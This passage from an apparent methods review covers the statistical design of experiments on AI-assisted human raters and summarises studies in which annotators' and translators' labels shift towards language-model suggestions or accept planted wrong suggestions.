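Dividing 0.08 by this gives a *z* statistic of 6.1. Chance alone would produce a value beyond ±1.96 only 5% of the time.

But each group has only 20 raters, and choices by the same rater tend to be alike. The *design effect* measures how much this inflates the variance. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives Kish's 1965 formula for clusters of equal size:

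design effect = 1 + (choices per rater − 1) × within-rater correlation

The within-rater correlation is the share of the variation in flips that comes from differences between raters. A correlation of 0.05 sounds negligible, but with 100 choices per rater the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.05, or 5.95. The standard error grows by the square root of that, which is 2.44, and *z* falls to 2.5:

| Within-rater correlation | Design effect | Equivalent number of independent choices per group | *z* |
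|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2,000 | 6.1 |
| 0.02 | 2.98 | 671 | 3.5 |
| 0.05 | 5.95 | 336 | 2.5 |
| 0.10 | 10.90 | 183 | 1.8 |

A correlation of 0.05 is quite plausible. It would mean that raters' underlying flip rates vary around 18% with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points. Correlations can be much larger. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name in their answers, reports a correlation of 0.258 among answers to the same prompt, so its 2,400 observations carried about as much information as 407 independent ones.

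Recruiting more raters helps far more than giving each rater more pairs. With a correlation of 0.05, doubling the pairs per rater raises *z* only from 2.5 to 2.6, while doubling the number of raters raises it to 3.5. An experiment with 100 pairs per rater would need about 25 raters per group for an 80% chance of detecting an eight-point difference, and about 100 raters per group for a four-point difference.

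Clustered standard errors can be too small when there are few clusters. *GYROval* (2026) cites about 50 clusters as the usual minimum and reports that tests with 11 to 20 produce false positives 8% to 12% of the time instead of 5%. A *permutation test* avoids the large-sample approximation behind these standard errors by shuffling the group labels among the 40 raters, as Prabhakaran and colleagues did with demographic profiles.

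The shuffling has to match the randomisation. If researchers randomised raters, the analyst must keep each rater's choices together. If they randomised recommendations item by item for each rater, the analyst should shuffle the recommendations within each rater.

Items vary too. When both groups judge the same 100 pairs, differences in difficulty largely cancel out, but assistance may affect some pairs more than others. A mixed model can include both raters and items:

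log-odds of choosing the recommended answer = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × assisted + rater effect + item effect + item×assistance effect

Here *b*₁ is the average effect of assistance, and the rater and item effects are crossed. If the effect on the flip rate varied between pairs with a standard deviation of 20 points, using only 100 pairs would raise the standard error from 3.2 points, which reflects the raters alone, to 3.8. The *z* statistic would then fall from 2.5 to 2.1. Leaving out the item×assistance effect would be reasonable only if the conclusion were limited to those 100 pairs.

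### One main outcome, chosen in advance

Researchers can test for an effect on flip rates, movement towards the recommendation, average scores and alpha. Even if assistance does nothing, five independent tests at the 5% level have a 23% chance of producing at least one significant result. Researchers can guard against this by *pre-registering* the study, which means publishing the main outcome, the sample size, the analysis and the timing of round 3 before collecting data.

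The plan should also include rules for excluding raters. Lazzaro and colleagues excluded eight of their 33 non-autistic participants because they suspected that the group's answers were fake. Such exclusions can be justified, but if assistance affects who gets excluded, the remaining groups are no longer a random split.

When several tests matter, the *Holm correction* limits false positives. With four tests, the smallest *p*-value must be below 0.05 ÷ 4, or 0.0125, the next below 0.05 ÷ 3, and so on, until one fails and the testing stops. *P*-values of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.20 would yield only one significant result. *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees* applies this correction to four interventions when testing whether their effects fade over two weeks. It directly compares the size of the effect at the two times, which is better than checking whether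 the effect is significant at each.

### Showing that an effect is small

A developer who wants to show that assistance leaves preferences unchanged needs more than a non-significant result. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports an effect of 0.187 immediately after conversations with an AI and the same effect 14 days later, with no detectable decay. But the 95% confidence interval for the loss ran from −0.092 to 0.091, so the effect could have shrunk or grown by almost half.

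*Equivalence testing* is used to check whether the data rule out every effect large enough to matter. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains the usual method, two one-sided tests. Researchers choose a margin, then test whether the effect is above the negative margin and whether it is below the positive one. If both tests are significant at the 5% level, the 90% confidence interval lies between the two margins.

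The margin should come from the smallest effect anyone would care about. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives an example from back pain research, where nine millimetres on a 100-millimetre scale is treated as the smallest important difference because that is when patients say they feel slightly better.

For AI ratings, the margin could be based on a decision that depends on them. Suppose a developer compares two models by how often raters prefer each one's answers, and a change of three percentage points could alter which model it releases. If the AI assistant always favoured one model, that model's share of preferences would rise by about as much as raters move towards the assistant's recommendation, so the margin is three percentage points of movement.

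Suppose that in round 3 assisted raters choose the previously recommended answer one point more often than the repeat group chooses its hidden recommendation. Each rater judges 100 pairs, and the within-rater correlation is 0.02:

| Raters per group | Standard error | 90% confidence interval | Conclusion with a three-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.7 points | −3.5 to 5.5 | Neither an effect nor equivalence |
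| 125 | 1.1 points | −0.8 to 2.8 | Equivalence |

Neither result differs significantly from zero, but only the larger study rules out an effect that could change the decision.

The two groups can have equivalent average movement even if individual ratings changed, because those changes can cancel out. The researchers would also need to show that the assisted group's flip rate, and how much that rate varies between raters, are close to the repeat group's, within margins set in advance for each.

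## What experiments with AI-assisted raters have shown

Researchers have mostly tested whether AI-assisted rating saves time or raises agreement, so their experiments lack some of the controls needed to detect a change in raters' preferences. The experiments do show that labels can move much closer to the AI's suggestions, and a few show whether the labels get better or worse.

### Labels that move towards the AI's

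In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), crowdworkers labelled 200 quotes from conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccines. They could give each quote several of 20 labels, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism" and "Getting back to normal". Five people labelled each quote. One group worked without AI labels, and three others saw GPT-4's labels as a plain list, as a list marked as coming from AI, or as highlighted answers on the form.

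| Measure | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions on screen |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five raters also gave | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that at least four gave | 24% | 56–65% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five gave | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's F1 score, with majority labels as the right answers | 0.47 | 0.79 |

F1 combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels that it finds. GPT-4's labels did not change, so its F1 score rose only because the standard moved towards them. When other raters saw suggestions from a second model, Llama 3.1, that model's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79. The 0.79 comes from the group that saw a plain list.

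The preprint gives 410 participants, but the published abstract by Schroeder and colleagues gives 350. The smaller number fits the design, which had seven groups, including replications with Llama and with conversations from Boston. Each group needed 50 people, each labeling 20 quotes, for all 200 quotes to be labeled five times.

Chance is unlikely to explain a change this large. A general fall in random error would not produce it either, because labels that most people reject would then become rarer. A more plausible alternative explanation is omission, since someone choosing from 20 labels will overlook some that apply, and a list of suggestions would remind them. For example, unassisted majorities gave the label "Basing decisions on data" to four quotes, while majorities who saw a plain list of suggestions gave it to 19. The extra 15 quotes may mention data, or raters may have accepted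 a loose reading they would never have thought of themselves.

The experiment included simple comprehension questions, which raters failed 11.6% of the time, with no significant difference between groups. Nearly everyone had agreed on the labels for these questions in a pilot, so they could detect inattention but not deference to GPT-4 on debatable quotes. Raters took 54 seconds per quote without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with them, partly because assisted raters also had to say how helpful the suggestions were.

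Each person worked in only one condition, so the results show a shift in the crowd's labels but cannot show how assistance changed any one person's labels.

Experts' labels also move towards the AI's. *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024) found that experts' labels for transcripts agreed with a language model's 43.9% of the time when the experts worked alone and 71.5% when they saw its suggestions. *Costs and Benefits of AI-Enabled Topic Modeling in P-20 Research* (Akter, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) adapted the design for six analysts, who identified topics in school improvement plans. Agreement with the model rose from 54.6% to 73.4%, and the analysts' average kappa with each other rose from 0.57 to 0.71. The rises in agreement with the model are consistent with experts copying it on 49% of labels in the first study and 41% in the second, or being persuaded by it on that many,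 and otherwise working as before.

Akter and colleagues also tested a third condition, in which the instructions warned analysts that the suggestions might anchor their judgment and asked them to be sceptical. Agreement with the model was still 71.4%, and the researchers conclude that simple warnings aren't enough. They may be right, but six analysts are too few to show that a warning has no effect. The analysts also worked in a fixed order, first alone, then with suggestions, then with suggestions and the warning, so they had already practised working with the suggestions when they read the warning. Practice could also explain why they were fastest in the last condition.

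A high acceptance rate for AI suggestions is weaker evidence that the AI influenced raters than a rise in agreement is. In *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) report that experts summarising news events adopted 60% of the details an AI had extracted, and that extraction took 25% less time. Experts working alone would have picked out many of the same details, so the 60% doesn't measure the AI's influence.

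### The same raters with and without help

In *ChatGPT, why can't anyone afford a house?*, Francis, Leuzinger and colleagues (2026) had the same people label social media comments about the housing market in two rounds. The labels covered how concerned the writer was, what affects affordability, and what makes the situation better or worse. Annotators worked alone in the first round and corrected a language model's labels in the second. Agreement was much higher in the second round, and both the frequency of labels and the combinations in which they appeared changed significantly. The model's own labels showed no similar shift, so differences between the comments are unlikely to explain the change.

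Francis and colleagues conclude that the model's labels eroded the annotators' subjectivity. However, the abstract mentions no group that worked without the model in both rounds. By the second round, the annotators had had more practice with the labels and more time to agree on what they meant, and either could have raised agreement. Practice explains the new distribution of labels less convincingly, although criteria can drift without AI, as they did in the EvalGen study.

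*Hybrid Annotation for Propaganda Detection* (2025) also reports an unassisted study followed by an assisted one. In the second study, a language model marked suspicious passages in tweets and named the propaganda technique in each. Annotators didn't see the model's verdict on the whole tweet, so they couldn't simply copy it, but the labelled passages made it easy to infer. Agreement rose, and the average time per tweet fell from 152 seconds to 41. Because the assisted study again came second, some of the gain could be due to experience with the task.

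In a small test for *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators first checked a language model's labels for the emotions in 40 texts. They agreed with each other and with the model 70% to 80% of the time. When they then worked without seeing the model's labels, agreement fell only slightly, but the work took about 50% longer. The researchers therefore kept the labels on screen for another 160 texts.

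Two people are too few to support that decision, and the order of the rounds makes the result hard to interpret. We would expect a small drop whether the model had no influence or its influence lasted after the labels were removed. An unassisted round at the start would have helped distinguish these explanations.

### Translators who repeated their work

Studies of machine translation provide better data on raters' ordinary inconsistency. Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, asked professional translators to mark the errors in German translations and then score each translation from 0 to 100. In the assisted version, a tool based on GPT-4 had already marked suspected errors. The translators could edit these marks, and the tool gave no scores. About 30% of the translators repeated their work two months later.

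| Measure | Unassisted | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of errors marked | 0.45 | 1.63 |
| Average score | 81.8 | 76.7 |
| Correlation between two translators' scores | 0.376 | 0.533 |
| Correlation with the same translator's scores two months later | 0.222 | 0.486 |

The last row is a rare example of a repeat baseline with and without AI. Assisted scores appear less noisy, but if the translators saw the same marks both times, any steady influence of those marks would also make their scores more consistent. The figures are also rough, since only about six of the 21 translators repeated their work. The unassisted translators apparently agreed with themselves less than with each other, which probably reflects the small sample.

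The average score may have fallen five points because the marks revealed real errors that unassisted translators missed, or because seeing a page covered in highlighted errors made the assisted translators harsher. Assisted scores correlated more closely than unassisted ones with a separate expert evaluation, which is some evidence for the first explanation. But the assisted translators and the tool both ranked GPT-4 as the best translation system in the test, and Zouhar and colleagues warn that the method is biased towards systems built on the same model as the tool. A developer that uses its own model to assist raters could have the same problem.

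No translator rated the same item in both conditions, so the study can't show how far any one translator's opinion moved. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025), in *MQM Re-Annotation*, came closer by having 18 professional translators review existing error marks made by the reviewer, another translator or an AI system. The researchers chose the source at random for each document and didn't tell the reviewers what it was.

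Reviewers left 81% to 83% of their own marks unchanged, depending on the language pair, compared with 62% to 67% of another translator's and 48% of the AI's. They therefore changed or deleted nearly a fifth of their own marks, and would probably have changed more if they had repeated the task without seeing their first marks. They also added new marks, equal to 30% to 41% of the original number, so much of the inconsistency came from errors they had missed the first time.

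Reviewers didn't know which marks came from an AI, so they couldn't defer to a mark because an AI had made it. They kept fewer of the AI's marks because they disagreed with more of them. This helps judge the quality of the AI's suggestions, but it doesn't show how raters would treat a suggestion they knew came from an AI.

### Accepting wrong suggestions

Riley and colleagues also planted false errors in one document per language pair by marking random words as major errors where none of three translators had found anything wrong. On average, reviewers kept 13% of these marks unchanged in Chinese–English and 25% in English–German. The median reviewer kept 9% and 13.5% respectively, while one kept 79%. The false marks appeared among a human translator's marks, so the test measures reviewers' willingness to accept existing marks, whatever their source.

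Zouhar and colleagues tested the opposite mistake by inserting nonsense into some translations without having the AI mark it. Translators with AI assistance marked the nonsense 71% of the time, compared with 56% for unassisted translators, although relying on the AI's marks should have made them miss it more often. But they scored the damaged version lower than the original in only 76% of cases, compared with 86% for unassisted translators. An analyst could therefore conclude that AI assistance made translators more or less attentive, depending on the measure used.

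*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on wrong suggestions, in which 2,784 people checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. Participants believed that an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had written them. Each person saw ten tables, and the last seven, which counted towards the results, had four wrong figures and three right ones. The researchers randomly varied whether participants who rejected a figure had to enter the correct one, whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong, and whether the most accurate 10% would earn a bonus.

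Having to enter the correct figure made people reject fewer of the suggested figures, both wrong and right. Overall accuracy was 68% with the extra work and 66% without it, and there was no difference after adjusting for participants' characteristics.

Neither the bonus nor the first three figures had a meaningful effect. The result for the figures seems to conflict with Zouhar and colleagues' finding that translators accepted 84% of the AI's marks just before a damaged translation and 73% just after it. But nonsense in a translation is easy to notice, and many of Beck and colleagues' participants may not have realised that the early figures were wrong. Zouhar and colleagues also looked only at the next document, so the loss of trust may have been brief.

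Whether participants caught the supposed AI's mistakes depended far more on the type of mistake than on the three experimental changes. Participants caught 82% of figures with wrong digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that broke the task's written rules. In one table, the suggestion was right for a technical reason few people knew, and only 21% accepted it.

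Everyone in the experiment saw suggestions, so the results show how the design of an assisted task affects acceptance but not how assistance compares with no assistance. The 31% therefore doesn't establish deference, because people working alone might have broken the same rules just as often.

Beck and colleagues also surveyed some participants about AI a week before the task. Those who viewed it more favourably let more wrong figures through and were less accurate, even after adjustment for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. The researchers couldn't assign attitudes at random, so some other difference between enthusiasts and sceptics might explain the result. An experiment on preference shift could measure attitudes in advance and test whether they predict who moves towards the AI.

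### When assistance improves accuracy

Jain and colleagues compared nine forms of assistance with an unassisted group that worked at the same time. Each group had about 72 people, and the main analysis covered 280 sentences on which the AI fact-checker had low confidence. Accuracy improved significantly, from 69.3% to 73.3%, only when people saw search results and quoted evidence without the AI's reasoning or verdict.

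That success is uncertain. Its *p*-value was 0.023, but with nine comparisons the Holm correction would require the smallest *p*-value to be below 0.0056. In a later wave with more practised raters, the same display had no detectable benefit (*p* = 0.647), and the fullest display, which showed reasoning, verdict and confidence, made raters significantly less accurate.

The null results differ in how the displays affected raters. Raters who saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdict were right on 86% of the sentences that the AI had judged correctly, compared with 71.3% for unassisted raters, but they relied too much on its wrong verdicts, so their average accuracy was almost unchanged. Showing arguments for both verdicts had no significant effect on accuracy, whether the AI had judged the sentence correctly or not. Jain and colleagues suggest that raters may have ignored this display, which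 was twice as long as the next longest. Researchers can't tell from overall accuracy alone whether raters ignored a display or were helped by it on some sentences and misled on others.

Combining people and AI was more accurate than using either alone. When Jain and colleagues used the AI's verdicts where it was confident and the majority verdicts of evidence-assisted raters elsewhere, accuracy over all 1,918 sentences was 91.3%. The AI alone scored 87.7%, and the same combination with unassisted raters scored 89.3%. But the evidence-assisted ratings came from a later round that earlier participants could join, and the researchers acknowledge that practice may have helped.

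Riley and colleagues also report gains from AI marks. Because no set of error marks is objectively correct, their standard was a set of marks that translators had reviewed a second time. Translators who started from an AI's marks agreed with this standard more than those who started without any marks in every comparison but one, which was a tie. They also took 2% to 12% less time. But the same three translators did all the work on each document, and some of those who set the standard also reviewed an AI's marks for the same translations. The AI's influence could therefore account for part of the closer agreement.

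*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a reward-model project, covers the task closest to RLHF, choosing between two AI answers. Annotators relabelled pairs that already had human-verified choices. People working without AI tools matched those choices 81% of the time on objective tasks and 76% on the others. With help from a language model, the figures were 87% and 77%. Adding similar examples from earlier labelling raised them to 93% and 84%.

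Language models helped most where there were facts to check, as we would expect if they supplied better information. The one-point gain on the more subjective tasks is too small to mean much. The verified choices are also human judgments, so matching them more often could mean better decisions or just a closer fit to the project's standards. The unassisted figures of 76% and 81% are close to the 77% of choices that people repeated in Clayton and colleagues' conjoint studies, so some of the mismatches may be ordinary response error. We can't tell how many without unassisted repeats of the same pairs.

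### Judgments after assistance ends

Very few of these experiments collected ratings after the AI's output was removed from the screen. *Divide, Cache, Conquer* did, but with two people and no earlier baseline. Zouhar and colleagues waited two months, but then repeated the same task. Vicente and Matute's tissue-sample experiment gives clearer evidence of a lasting influence, but its task had correct answers.

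The table lists the controls in each of the main studies. A dash marks a control that is absent or unreported.

| Study | Unassisted repeat baseline | Random assignment | Repeats within a session | Known answers | Later unassisted rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schroeder and colleagues | – | Separate groups, method unreported | – | Comprehension questions only | – |
| Choi and colleagues | – | – | – | – | – |
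| Akter and colleagues | – | Documents balanced across conditions, fixed order | – | – | – |
| Francis and colleagues | – | No, unassisted round first | – | – | – |
| *Hybrid Annotation for Propaganda Detection* | – | No, unassisted study first | – | – | – |
| *Divide, Cache, Conquer* | – | No, assisted phase first | – | – | Yes, two people |
| Zouhar and colleagues | Yes, after two months | Separate groups, method unreported | – | Inserted nonsense | – |
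| Riley and colleagues | Partial, with own marks visible | Yes, for each document | – | Planted false errors | – |
| Beck and colleagues | – | Yes, but everyone saw suggestions | – | Yes | – |
| Jain and colleagues | No, but an unassisted group at the same time | Separate groups, method unreported | – | Yes | – |
| *Skywork-Reward-V2* | – | – | – | Human-verified choices | – |
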